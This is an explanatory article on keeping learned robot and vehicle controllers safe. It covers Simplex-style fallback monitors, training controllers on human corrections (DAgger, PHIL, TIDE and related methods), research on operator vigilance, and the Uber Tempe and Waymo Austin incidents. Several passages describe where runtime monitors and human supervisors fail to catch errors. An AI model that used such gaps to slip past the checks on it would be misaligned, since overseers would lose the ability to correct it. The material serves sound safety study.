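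Later work has modified this idea. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) describes a system that also retrains the network after a switch. The system penalises the command that caused the switch, then trains the network on the fallback's commands, so it does not have to simulate what the network would have done. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes how learned and verified components can cooperate in perception, the part of the software that interprets sensor data.

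Simplex appeals to companies that retrain often mainly because its safety argument covers the switch and the fallback, so a new network should not need a new argument. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) warns that the argument carries over to a new network only under certain conditions, which a common way of certifying such systems violates. Engineers therefore have to check that their proof is independent of the network before relying on it for the next version.

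### Retreating and trying again

A robot arm that stalls halfway through a task may be safe but still need help. Sheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared ways of getting a stalled arm moving again in *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* They used π0.5, a vision-language-action model from Physical Intelligence, on four simulated tasks and left its parameters unchanged.

The learned corrector is a small network trained on successful rescues. When a monitor detects a stall, the corrector moves the arm for 40 time steps and then returns control to π0.5. The simple alternative is a script that takes the same 40 steps to return the joints to their positions from 120 steps earlier.

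Because π0.5 chooses its movements partly at random, a run that seemed to be rescued might have succeeded on a second try anyway. The researchers therefore re-ran each scene without intervention. On one task, hitting a block with a hammer, π0.5 succeeded in 54 percent of its runs. Per 100 runs, a plain re-run turned about 20 of the 46 failures into successes and about 20 of the 54 successes into failures, so the total did not change. The corrector turned about 29 failures into successes and about 16 successes into failures. The net gain was 13.5 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from 9.4 to 17.7.

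The script did at least as well, gaining 14.9 points when triggered by the same monitor and 15.3 when triggered by a simple timer. Sheng and colleagues detected no difference between the script and the corrector, but the results did not consistently meet their stricter test for equivalence. Just pausing the arm made no detectable difference.

Neither method detectably helped on the other three tasks, which were rotating a QR code and placing one object to the left or right of another. The corrector changed the success rate by +0.6, +2.3 and −0.8 points. In a smaller test with the same monitor, the script changed it by −0.9, −5.6 and +1.5 points. When placing objects to the left, the retreat seemed to spoil runs that would otherwise have succeeded. The researchers did not test any hardware, but they warn that a badly timed retreat on a real robot could cause a collision.

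*RoboRecover* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) started robot policies in the middle of simulated tasks that had already gone wrong, for instance after the robot had lost its grip. Good performance in ordinary runs did not predict good recovery. On a simulator called LIBERO, one policy succeeded in 98.8 percent of ordinary runs but recovered in only 48 percent of the runs that began after a failure. The policy that recovered most often, π0.5, did so in 64.4 percent.

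Rewinding π0.5 by 30 steps raised its success rate to 74.0 percent, and letting a separately trained controller act for 30 steps raised it to 71.2 percent. When a monitor chose when to intervene, the rates were 77.0 and 75.5 percent, respectively. But rewinding a simulator also puts every object back where it was. A real arm can retrace its path, but doing so does not repair a jar it has dropped and broken.

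Li and colleagues also let a person take over in 50 LIBERO scenarios. The person completed the task in 41 of them (82 percent) when taking over at the point where the task had gone wrong, and in 44 (88 percent) when the policy carried on until a monitor raised an alarm. The difference is too small to show that waiting for the alarm is better. The researchers treat the results only as an exploratory reference, because there were so few scenarios and a human was in control. The comparison with π0.5's 64.4 percent is also rough, since that figure comes from a set of 200 scenarios.

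### Cooling a data centre

Many industrial plants change slowly enough to allow several checks on each command. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a learned system that Google and its AI company DeepMind jointly developed in 2016 to recommend settings for the cooling equipment in Google's data centres. At first, the data-centre managers decided whether to follow each recommendation. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reports that this arrangement reduced the cooling systems' energy use by around 40 percent. In 2018, Google gave the system direct control at several sites, and people went from approving each recommendation to supervising the system.

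According to the trade publication Cooling Post, the software takes readings from thousands of sensors every five minutes and predicts how combinations of actions would affect energy use. It picks the actions that would use the least energy while meeting the safety constraints. The data centre's local control system verifies these actions before carrying them out. The news site 9to5Google reports eight safeguards, including one that discards actions in which the system has low confidence. The cloud software and then the local control system then check the remaining actions against the constraints.

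The operators write the safety constraints themselves, and according to IT Brief Australia, Google deliberately limited how far the system may optimise. Operators can also leave AI control at any time, and the plant then returns to its on-site rules and heuristics without interrupting the cooling.

This description of the system comes from Google itself. As described, the checks would catch a command that breaks a constraint, but not one that wastes energy within the permitted range. The operators' right to take back control is more useful here than on a fast machine, because this system makes one round of decisions in the time the pendulum's monitor took to make 150,000 checks.

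### Where fallbacks fail

Stopping a machine does not always make it safe. A car that brakes to a halt on a level crossing or in the fast lane of a motorway may be in more danger than before, and an aircraft cannot stop in flight. The fallback for such machines must be able to keep driving or flying them until they reach a safe place, which makes it more complicated and harder to verify than one that only stops the machine.

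Sometimes the controlled system has no safe state to reach. The artificial pancreas of Phan and colleagues can at most turn off the insulin pump, which has no effect on the insulin already in the patient's body. The monitor therefore has to block an overdose before the pump delivers it. If a patient reacts to insulin more strongly than the model predicts, the monitor may allow a dose that no later command can undo.

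A fallback can also fail together with the learned controller. If both rely on a distance sensor that cannot detect a glass door, the learned controller will drive towards the door and the monitor will not brake. Running a second copy of the same software does not help either. *GURU* notes that nuclear engineers worry most about software faults shared by every identical copy, and that their established defence is to use different designs. Results from Li and colleagues also favour switching to an alternative. On a second simulator, four policies recovered from their own failures in only 15 to 20 percent of attempts, whereas the best alternative for each recovered in 58 to 70 percent. Part of that gap arises because the researchers had picked situations in which the original policy had failed.

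Giving a safeguard too much power is also dangerous. On the Boeing 737 MAX, an automatic system called MCAS could change the angle of the aircraft's nose to prevent a stall. *Is Boeing 737-MAX Still Safe?* (2023) attributes the great authority MCAS originally had to a lack of trust in pilots during stalls. MCAS contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019. Boeing then redesigned it to give pilots more control, and the paper hypothesizes that the new version no longer prevents stalls that a pilot's dangerous commands could cause.

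A fallback protects only against the dangers its designers wrote into the switching rule. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that most such filters for cars deal with collisions, road boundaries and individual manoeuvres. They do not check whether the car can still complete its route, so it can pass every safety check and still end up somewhere from which it cannot finish the trip. In the warehouse, a Simplex monitor will not stop an arm from packing the wrong shampoo, because the arm stays within its limits on speed and distance.

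## How does a person's correction teach a controller?

A fallback controller can stop an arm from crushing a carton, but the learned controller will grip the next carton the same way unless someone changes it. People can change it by showing it what to do. In the simplest method, imitation learning, a person guides the arm through the task a few dozen times, and engineers train a network to output the action the person took in each recorded situation. Corrections during service also supply examples, but the person makes these corrections while the network is running the arm.

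### Why demonstrations are not enough

Imitation is reliable only near the recorded situations. Suppose a pick takes 100 control steps, and the network chooses a wrong action in 1 percent of the situations the demonstrations cover. A wrong action can move the arm somewhere the demonstrator never went, where the 1 percent error rate no longer applies, so one mistake can lead to more. This is called compounding error. In the worst case, every action after the first mistake is also wrong. The arm then has a 63 percent chance of going wrong at some point in the pick, and on average it acts wrongly in about 37 of the 100 steps, compared with one step if each mistake affected only its own step.

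Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a general limit. For a run of T steps that each cost between 0 and 1,

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

Here J(π) is the controller's expected total cost, J(π\*) is the demonstrator's, and ε is the controller's error rate in situations that the demonstrator met. One factor of T is the number of steps at which the first mistake can happen, and the other is the number of steps it can affect. With 100 steps and an error rate of 0.01, the limit on the extra cost is 100. This limit is uninformative because 100 steps can never cost more than 100 in total.

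Recording more demonstrations of the same kind may not help. Ross and colleagues trained a simple controller to steer a kart in a video game by imitating laps a person drove. The track floats in space, so the kart can fall off. More laps did not make the kart fall less often, because the laps were all very similar and didn't show how to get back from the edge. In a second game, Super Mario Bros., a controller imitated a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The controller often got stuck against an obstacle, because no demonstration began from that position.

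### The DAgger algorithm

Ross and colleagues' remedy, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), is to collect the expert's answers in the situations the controller itself gets into.

1. The expert performs the task, and engineers train a first controller on the recordings.
2. That controller performs the task, mistakes included.
3. For every situation it reached, the expert supplies the action he or she would have taken.
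4. Engineers add these answers to all the earlier data and train a new controller on the whole collection.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep whichever controller does best in a test.

In the early rounds, the expert may also take control part of the time, so that a poor first controller does not fill the training data with situations a better one would never reach.

In the kart game, each round was one lap, or about 1,000 recorded situations. After 5 rounds the kart almost never fell off the track, and after 15 it never did. With an earlier method, which mixed the controllers from all its rounds, the kart still fell off about twice a lap after 20 rounds.

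The improvement in theory comes from a second limit:

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon$$

In this formula, ε is the error rate in the situations the controller itself encounters, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over at the next step. With the same numbers as before, the extra cost is at most 1 × u. If the expert can undo any mistake within about five steps, u is about 5, so the extra cost is at most about 5. If a mistake can't be undone, such as crushing a carton, u can be as large as T, and the limit goes back to 100.

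An error rate of 0.01 is also harder to reach in the second formula, because a controller that matches the expert in 99 percent of familiar situations may do much worse in the situations its own mistakes lead to. DAgger cannot make the error small if no available controller fits all the collected answers. It is guaranteed only to produce at least one controller that does nearly as well as the best single fit to the collected data, after a number of rounds that grows roughly in proportion to uT.

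That proof assumes unlimited runs in every round and a training error with one clear minimum. The second assumption suits the simple linear controllers in these games but not deep networks. With only a few runs per round, the number of rounds needed for the guarantee grows with the square of the run's length, reaching the order of a million for a 1,000-step lap. The kart needed 15 rounds, so the theory is more useful for explaining why the method works than for predicting how long it takes.

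### Who decides when the person takes over

DAgger is awkward for human experts because people normally steer by watching the effect of their steering. When the controller is driving a kart, for example, the expert has to move a joystick that has no effect. On a real robot, it is also unsafe to let a bad controller continue just to record what the expert would do.

Later methods therefore let the person take over, and they differ in whether the person or the robot decides when. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) trace this history in *UniIntervene++*. In HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger, from 2019), the supervisor watches and takes control whenever it seems necessary, and training then uses the actions from these takeovers. In ThriftyDAgger, from 2021, the robot requests help when its situation looks new or risky.

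In the warehouse, HG-DAgger would require a person to watch every pick the controller is supposed to learn from. ThriftyDAgger would free that person for other work, but it relies on a kind of runtime monitor to decide when to request help, so it would not request help with failures the monitor misses, such as picking the wrong shampoo.

### What a takeover tells the training algorithm

A takeover shows what the person did, but it also suggests that something was wrong shortly before. If an operator takes the controls as a box begins to slip and lowers it gently, HG-DAgger learns from the lowering but does not learn that the grip two seconds earlier was bad.

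Three older methods used more of this information. As Lin and colleagues describe it, Sirius treats takeovers both as examples to copy and as evidence of how far the person trusted the robot, and weights the recorded actions accordingly. RLIF uses reinforcement learning, in which a controller tries actions and training favors those that earn higher rewards. The start of an intervention counts as a negative reward, so the controller learns to avoid actions that lead to takeovers. RLIF needs the person to intervene at sensible times, even if their own actions are not especially good.

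HIL-SERL rewards the robot for succeeding at the task itself. It stores the person's corrections with both the demonstrations and the robot's own experience, and trains on a mixture of the two. The corrections lead the robot to successes it might take a very long time to find by chance, and the reward then lets it improve on them. The method was still strong in 2026, but it needed a lot of human work. When Lin and colleagues ran it on five real tasks, it averaged 84 percent success with a human intervention rate of 54 percent.

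### Learning from good and bad attempts

Physical Intelligence, the company behind π0.5, combined demonstrations, corrections and the robot's unaided attempts in a method called RECAP. In *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) describe how RECAP trains a newer vision-language-action model, also called $\pi^{*}_{0.6}$.

First, the robot attempts the task, people record whether each attempt succeeded, and an expert may step in to correct a mistake. Next, engineers train a second network, the value function, to predict from the camera images how many steps remain until success. They use it to judge each stretch of movement by its advantage, which is roughly

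$$A = n_{\text{before}} - N - n_{\text{after}}$$

where n is the predicted number of remaining steps, before and after the stretch, and N is the number of steps the stretch took. Suppose the value function predicts 40 remaining steps. If it predicts 25 after the next 10 steps, the robot is 5 steps ahead of expectations and the advantage is +5. If it still predicts 38, perhaps because the gripper fumbled the box, the advantage is −8.

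Finally, the engineers retrain the model on all the data, with an extra input that marks each movement as good or bad according to its advantage. When the model is in use, they always set this input to "good". The model can learn from failed attempts without copying them, whereas methods that copy only the best attempts discard much of the data. The engineers can then repeat all three steps.

Amin and colleagues tested the model on making espresso, folding laundry and assembling cardboard boxes. On some of the hardest tasks, RECAP more than doubled the number of completed tasks per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. The robot made espresso for 13 hours straight and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours. These results are for the whole method, so they do not show how much the corrections contributed. The model had also already been trained on tens of thousands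 of hours of demonstrations on many robots, which few warehouses could collect themselves.

### When the corrections are poor

An operator can correct an industrial arm fairly easily with a joystick, but correcting a humanoid robot is much harder because the operator has to match its whole posture and both hands before taking over. *ROVE* (2026), from the robotics division of the carmaker XPENG, reports that even skilled operators often hesitate, pull a hand back or spend time adapting to the robot's pose. A controller that copies everything they do will also learn the hesitation.

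ROVE divides each corrected attempt into the robot's own run, the operator's period of adaptation, and the recovery. Each step carries a penalty of 1 point, and the end of adaptation carries a penalty of 500, the same as a failed attempt. The value function therefore gives low scores to everything that led up to that point, including the operator's fumbling, while the recovery after it counts as a success.

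The method also makes the value function deliberately optimistic. Suppose operators twice rescued the robot from the same position, once in 20 steps and once in 60. An ordinary value function would predict the average, 40 steps. If training gives the better outcome nine times as much weight, the prediction is 24, and the slow rescue looks clearly bad. The method favours good outcomes that people actually achieved, but if the quick rescue was partly luck, the prediction is too optimistic.

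The researchers tested ROVE on wiping a whiteboard and putting bread in a toaster. Over three rounds of attempts and corrections, the success rate rose from 45 to 80 percent on the whiteboard and from 57 to 87 percent on the toaster. HG-DAgger, which copied the corrections directly, did worse on both tasks than the controller trained on demonstrations alone, and its movements were often hesitant. Adding demonstrations also raised the success rate, but the resulting controllers rarely recovered from a failure as ROVE's did.

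In *When, Where, and What to Correct*, Singh, Caniot and colleagues (2026) at the University of Maryland and the robot maker Enchanted Tools found that copying can fail on a much simpler arm movement. They trained controllers on about 55 demonstrations per task to stack trays, insert a marker into a narrow groove and stack cups with one arm of a humanoid robot. The robot usually reached the right area but missed slightly at the end. Over 8 to 10 runs per task, a person used a handheld device to add small adjustments to the controller's movements.

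Adaptive residual correction (ARC) leaves the original controller unchanged and trains a small add-on to make the same kind of adjustments as the human corrections. It uses those corrections to set when the add-on may act and in which directions. The arm has seven joints, but two or three combinations of joint movements accounted for at least 96 percent of the corrections (measured by squared size), so the add-on only has to search among those combinations. It then tries small adjustments by itself and learns from the task's reward which ones help.

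| Controller | Trays | Marker | Cups | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7 of 12 | 3 of 12 | 2 of 12 | 12 of 36 |
| With an add-on that copies the corrections | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 3 of 12 | 11 of 36 |
| With ARC | 12 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 8 of 12 | 27 of 36 |

With only 12 runs per task, the success rate on each task is uncertain. Seven successes, for example, are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 32 to 81 percent. The difference in the totals, however, is too large to attribute to chance.

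Singh and colleagues argue that a person chooses a correction for one moment, and that it may not lead to success, for example because it nudges a neighbouring cup. On the same recorded situations, the typical adjustment was 0.14 degrees with ARC and 0.52 degrees with a copying add-on restricted to the same directions. The success rates in the table are for a different copying add-on that could move all seven joints freely, so part of its poor result may come from that freedom rather than from the copying.

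### Why the moment before a correction matters

ARC's add-on needs a gate, a switch that turns it on at the right moment. Singh and colleagues trained one gate on situations in which a person was correcting the robot and others in which nobody was. When they then let the original controller run 10 times without help, this gate never turned on. A gate trained on the five recorded situations just before each correction turned on in all 10 runs.

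The first gate failed because it learned from recordings made during corrections, when a person had already moved the arm. Suppose the marker is drifting to the right of the groove and a person pushes the arm to the left. The recordings then show the arm in positions the controller would not have reached by itself, and the gate can learn to recognise those positions. They never appear when the robot works alone, because nobody pushes the arm. The marker still drifts to the right, but the gate has learned nothing about that drift. DAgger addresses the same problem, a difference between the situations in training and those the machine encounters in use.

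The five situations before a correction come from the controller's own movements, so they look the same whether or not a person is about to step in. Singh and colleagues did not train the gate on any recordings made during corrections.

The gate turned on in all ten runs, but it did not necessarily turn on every time it should have, and the robot did not necessarily succeed. In recordings kept out of training, the gate for the marker task detected 17 of the 36 moments when a person began to correct the robot. The gate also reflects one operator's habits, so someone who steps in earlier or later would produce a different gate.

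### Correcting a movement before it happens

The operator may still step in too late, after the gripper has missed the carrot it was meant to grasp. The correction then begins with backing out of the mistake, and the controller may learn to back out when nothing is wrong.

In *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the operator wears a headset that shows the controller's planned path over the real scene. The controller plans 30 movements at a time, at 20 per second, so the operator sees up to 1.5 seconds ahead. It updates the plan every half second. The operator holds a trigger to take control of the arm and releases the trigger to give control back.

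The controller keeps planning while the person steers, though its plans do not reach the motors. This gives pairs of movements that start from the same position: the plan that the person overrode, A⁻, and the movement that the robot carried out instead, A⁺. The method, called PHIL, trains on both with the loss

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\ell(A^-) - \ell(A^+)]\big)$$

where ℓ measures how poorly the controller reproduces a movement, σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how sharply the loss responds. The loss falls as the controller gets closer to the correction than to its own rejected plan. The training also includes the original demonstrations. PHIL infers that a plan was bad from the fact that the operator was still holding the trigger, so an operator who is slow to let go may mark good plans as bad.

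Jiang and colleagues tested two kinds of controller on real tasks: picking up a banana, folding a towel, putting a carrot in a pot and putting a lemon in a drawer. They skipped the banana task for the second controller, a pretrained vision-language-action model, because it already did that task well. Each correction session had only five runs. Averaged over tasks and numbers of demonstrations, the first controller's success rate was 30 percent before any corrections, 44 percent with HG-DAgger and 70 percent with PHIL. The second controller's rate was 32 percent before corrections, 58 percent with HG-DAgger and 77 percent with PHIL.

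Two things changed at once in this comparison, since HG-DAgger learned from corrections made without the headset. The researchers therefore tested each combination separately, using the first controller with few demonstrations and 25 runs for each result. The table gives success rates in percent. "Mixed" means two runs with the preview and three without.

| Training | Corrections | Banana | Towel | Carrot | Lemon | Average |
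|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 36 | 24 | 4 | 0 | 16 |
| Copying (HG-DAgger) | without preview | 56 | 48 | 24 | 20 | 37 |
| Copying (HG-DAgger) | with preview | 56 | 40 | 28 | 36 | 40 |
| Copying (HG-DAgger) | mixed | 60 | 52 | 36 | 60 | 52 |
| Comparing pairs (PHIL) | without preview | 48 | 36 | 24 | 16 | 31 |
| Comparing pairs (PHIL) | with preview | 56 | 68 | 52 | 40 | 54 |
| Comparing pairs (PHIL) | mixed | 16 | 20 | 0 | 12 | 12 |

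The preview barely helped when the controller only copied the corrections, and comparing pairs helped only when combined with the preview. Plain copying of mixed corrections did about as well as PHIL at its best, but PHIL trained on mixed corrections did worse than the controller it had started from. Jiang and colleagues conclude only that the benefit of mixing depends on the training method. PHIL's weakness could matter a good deal in practice, because a warehouse where some operators step in early and others late would collect mixed corrections by default.

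The preview had a clearer effect on needless recoveries, such as backing away from an object that the gripper was approaching correctly. Controllers trained with HG-DAgger on corrections made without the preview performed 214 needless recoveries in 120 successful runs, while those trained on previewed corrections performed 21 in the same number of runs.

PHIL uses rejected plans much as the Neural Simplex experiments of Phan and colleagues use penalties, to teach the controller from mistakes it would have made.

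### Retraining while the robot works

In most of these methods, people first collect corrections and engineers then retrain the controller. Gu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Training in Deployment*, do both at once. Their system, TIDE, uses eight large graphics processors to retrain a controller with 3 billion parameters while a two-armed robot keeps working. The robot receives a new version after every five successful runs, but never during a run.

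TIDE marks each short stretch of movement with its source, human or controller, and trains on both. When the robot works alone, TIDE sets the marker to "human". The marker doesn't record quality, but people mostly step in where the controller struggles, so the human stretches show how to get through the hard parts. TIDE trains only on runs that a person has confirmed as successful.

The four tasks were inserting a screwdriver bit into a holder, folding a towel, hanging a towel and packing a chain into a box. Each took less than an hour from the first supervised run to the final controller, not counting setup and final testing. For the screwdriver bit, the data came from 41 runs totaling 21.6 minutes. A person was in control for 3.69 percent of that time, or about 48 seconds, but somebody had to supervise the whole session.

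Gu and colleagues tested each final controller in 20 runs without help. TIDE did better on all four tasks than either the starting controller or a controller trained on an equal amount of new demonstrations. They also trained a controller by the same method, but only after collecting all the corrections. TIDE matched it on the screwdriver-bit task and completed only one or two more of the 20 runs on each of the other tasks. Retraining during the session therefore makes improvements available sooner, but these tests do not show that it makes the final controller better.

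Marking the source seemed to help. On the two-stage screwdriver task, TIDE completed 32 of 40 stages, compared with 26 without the markers and 27 when it trained only on the human stretches of the session. The researchers did not repeat the training sessions, so some of the difference may come from chance. They also did not test whether the controller kept its skills over the longer term, and retraining can damage old skills.

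Lin and colleagues go further and hand most of the correcting to software. Their system, UniIntervene++, chooses among three ways of moving the arm: the controller that is still learning, a program that steers the arm back towards a successful demonstration, and a script of standard motions for the task. It learns during training which choice leads to the best results, and receives a small penalty whenever it uses the program or the script. It also withholds help at regular intervals, because constant help would hide whether the controller still needs it. A person remains available for emergencies.

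UniIntervene++ averaged 90 percent on the five tasks where HIL-SERL averaged 84 percent, with a human intervention rate of 0.77 percent. The tasks included inserting a USB plug and folding a towel. People still have to provide the demonstrations, and the script works only if the system can locate the objects and find a feasible plan. The approach therefore suits tasks for which somebody can describe a workable solution in advance, and helps little when the arm meets something that neither the demonstration nor the script covers.

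### What corrections cannot teach

A person can correct only what happens while they are supervising. A correction session of 41 picks, the number of runs in TIDE's screwdriver task, has about a 0.4 percent chance of including the loosely tied bag of marbles, which comes up once in 10,000 picks. Someone would have to supervise about 30,000 picks, or three full days of the warehouse's work, to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it. Engineers can put a bag of marbles in a bin on purpose, but only once they know that such bags cause trouble. If no supervisor has met or thought of a situation, there is no correction for it, and the controller's behaviour depends on how well it generalises from other cases.

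Supervisors also miss mistakes they could have corrected, which can be worse for training than a gap in the data. If an arm packs the wrong shampoo and the person confirms the run as successful, a method like TIDE will train on that run as a good example.

A correction may also depend on something the controller cannot sense. An operator might stop a lift because the pump sounds weak, but if the controller receives only camera images and joint positions, the recording shows her stopping an ordinary lift for no visible reason. The controller may then learn to stop at random or learn nothing, and more corrections of this kind will not help until engineers add a microphone or a pressure reading.

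Even a good correction shows only an action, not the reason for it. Suppose an operator moves a glass jar away from a heavy tin in a shipping box. She may want to keep glass away from heavy things, to put jars in corners, or just to make room for the next item. All three reasons fit the correction, and how the controller later packs a china cup depends on which one its training happens to favour. The operator could show which reason she had by correcting several different cases, or an engineer could write the rule into the code around the network.

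## How well do people notice and correct a machine's errors?

Training on corrections works only if the people watching a controller notice its mistakes and respond to them well. Psychologists doubted both long before anyone trained robots this way. In the classic paper, *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge observed that designers may automate a process plant because they consider its operators unreliable, yet leave those operators the tasks they could not work out how to automate. These often include rescuing the plant when the automation fails, which is the hardest part of the job and one the operators hardly ever practise.

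### Why watching is hard

People who watch for rare events quickly get worse at it. In an experiment from the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people spend two hours watching a pointer move round a blank dial in equal steps and report whenever it jumped two steps at once. They missed about 15 percent of the jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter after that. Bainbridge cites Mackworth's work for her claim that nobody, however motivated, can maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Her claim is a bit strong, since Mackworth's subjects still caught most of the jumps even after the first half hour.

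But those jumps came every two or three minutes on average. In the invented warehouse, a person supervising all the arms would see a failure about every 14 minutes. If retraining cut the failures to 10 a day, that person would see one only every 2.4 hours, so a better controller makes the supervisor's job harder.

A person who only watches also loses track of what the machine is doing, which researchers call being out of the loop. Bainbridge describes operators of manually controlled plants who came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the process before they took over. An operator who has to take over from a failing automatic system within seconds can't do this. The operator's manual skills have probably faded too, and the situation is likely to be unusual and to require more skill than normal. Automatic control can also compensate for a developing fault so well that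 operators don't notice it until they can no longer manage it.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system recommends even when other evidence contradicts it. In one study, every pilot who received a false automated alert to shut down an engine did so, although they insisted in interviews that they would only have reduced its power to idle. In another study, experienced air traffic controllers in a simulation used a device that flagged aircraft on conflicting paths several minutes ahead. When the device failed near the end of the simulation, considerably fewer of them spotted the conflict than when they handled the traffic manually.

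Bainbridge argues that checking a computer's decisions can be impossible. If a plant uses a computer because it makes better decisions than people do, people can't reliably judge those decisions. How far this applies to a learned controller depends on the job. Anyone can see that a robot arm has dropped a jar, but few operators could tell whether a data centre's cooling settings are wasting 5 percent of its energy.

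Strauch (2017), a retired accident investigator, found that the problems Bainbridge raised were still unresolved more than three decades later. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) objects to the field's tendency to treat variation in human performance as a liability, and argues that few of the field's usual solutions would work without that variation. An operator who improvises a way to free a jammed arm, for example, is departing from the procedure as much as one who makes a mistake. Bainbridge would probably have agreed, since she thought it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them for intelligence.

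### The safety driver in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Uber relied on the safety driver behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

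The car was travelling at about 45 mph at night when its sensors detected a woman pushing a bicycle across the road, 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or "other", and never predicted her path correctly. It registered an imminent collision only 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed it to then delay hard braking for one second in case the alarm was false, which also gave the driver time to take over. After that second, the software still did not brake hard, because Uber had ruled out emergency braking that could only make a crash less severe.

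The driver's phone was streaming a television show. She looked down about 6 seconds before the impact, looked up about 1 second before it, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian. She had been looking down for 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads, and had looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to respond, which would probably have been enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

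The driver deliberately broke the rules by watching television at the wheel, so fading attention alone does not explain the crash. The NTSB nevertheless calls such prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the reduced attention people pay to a system that rarely fails. She had completed this route 73 times with the software in control. Uber also caught 18 of its drivers violating its phone policy in the 11 months to February 2018, even though supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings from the cameras inside the cars.

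About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew from two people to one, who had to watch the road and also record unusual events on a tablet. The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the driver's failure to monitor the road and the system. It listed Uber's poor oversight of its drivers and its lack of measures against complacency as contributing causes.

### How good the corrections are

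Attentive supervisors can still make poor corrections. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) recorded how eight people, all familiar with operating robots remotely, supervised a simulated robot arm. Each person supervised three pick-and-place or assembly tasks while the controller was still learning them, for a total of 24 training runs and about 2,000 attempts. The participants watched two camera views on a screen and could take over with a hand-held 3D controller.

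People mostly took over from the robot when its progress had stalled. To measure progress, the researchers trained a reference controller for each task, along with a value function that estimates how close a situation is to success. This estimate had typically levelled off or fallen before a takeover. But the quality of the robot's latest action was nearly the same whether or not somebody took over, which is a problem for training methods that treat a takeover as a sign that the action just before it was bad.

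The finding partly reflects the study's protocol, under which participants stepped in when they judged that the robot was failing or making too little progress. Stalls also predict interventions only weakly. In recordings set aside for testing, a model based on stalls found 61 percent of the interventions, but only 17.5 percent of the moments it flagged were real interventions. A model based on the quality of the latest action scored 45 and 11 percent on these two measures, and random guessing scored about 8 percent on both.

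To judge the corrections, Teegavarapu and colleagues compared the person's action with the robot's action, using a score that behaves roughly like

$$Q^*(s,a) \approx \gamma^{\,n(s,a)}$$

Here n is the number of steps the reference controller would need to finish the task after action a in situation s, and γ is a number slightly below 1. If γ is 0.99, an action that leaves 40 steps scores 0.67 and one that leaves 50 scores 0.61, so the first action is better.

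By this measure, the person's action was better than the robot's in 51.8 to 69.9 percent of corrections, depending on the participant. If people had no advantage, the figure would be about 50 percent. About 30 percent of whole takeovers left the robot further from success than when the person took over. On average, finishing the task after an action during a takeover took 3.2 times as many steps as it would have after the best available action, compared with 1.9 times for actions in ordinary demonstrations.

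The measure can be unfair to people because it assumes that the reference controller finishes the task. If that controller has learned to grasp a can from the left and a person moves to grasp it from the right, the person's action may score badly even though it would have worked. Teegavarapu and colleagues think such differences in strategy explain much of the gap between people's corrections and what the controllers finally learned. The percentage also ignores how much difference each correction makes, so one that prevents a failure counts no more than one that saves a single step.

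Eight people are too few to establish how good supervisors' corrections are in general, and the 200,000 recorded time steps do not make up for this because they all come from the same eight people. A sample of this size can still show that a pattern is common. All eight stepped in after stalls, and all eight were less efficient when correcting than when demonstrating. For either pattern, if only half of such people behaved that way, the chance that all eight would do so is 1 in 256. However, the true share could be as low as about 63 percent.

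The conditions were also unlike those in most workplaces. The participants were experienced, nothing could break, and the robot was still learning, so it failed often enough to keep its supervisor busy. Someone watching a mature controller on a night shift might well do worse. But people may do much better when the right response is obvious, such as "stop".

### A wrong answer in Austin

On 12 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car in Austin, Texas, correctly stopped for a school bus and then drove past it because of a person's mistake. Waymo had issued a software recall about a month earlier over cars passing school buses. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account.

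The bus was picking up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. The Waymo car, empty and coming the other way, was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars passed the bus in the lane beside the Waymo car. The Waymo car's software sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" After another car had passed, an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it did the same. No crash occurred. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, five of them ordinary passenger vehicles.

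The NTSB released this account on 3 March 2026, while its investigation was open, and its case page still listed the investigation as open in September. The agency had not explained why the agent answered "No".

In *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), Senator Edward J. Markey's office asks whether a slow connection or the lack of a US driving licence played a part. Neither seems very likely. Waymo told Markey's office that the average one-way delay for its agents in the United States is 150 milliseconds. Unless the connection was far slower than usual that morning, the delay would hardly matter, because the bus stood still with its stop arms out while several cars went by. The Waymo agents who don't need a US licence work overseas, and this one was in Michigan.

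The prompt may have contributed, though this is speculation. It asks both whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are on, and "No" could answer either question. A hurried agent who looked between flashes of the lights could answer "No" about a vehicle that was clearly a school bus.

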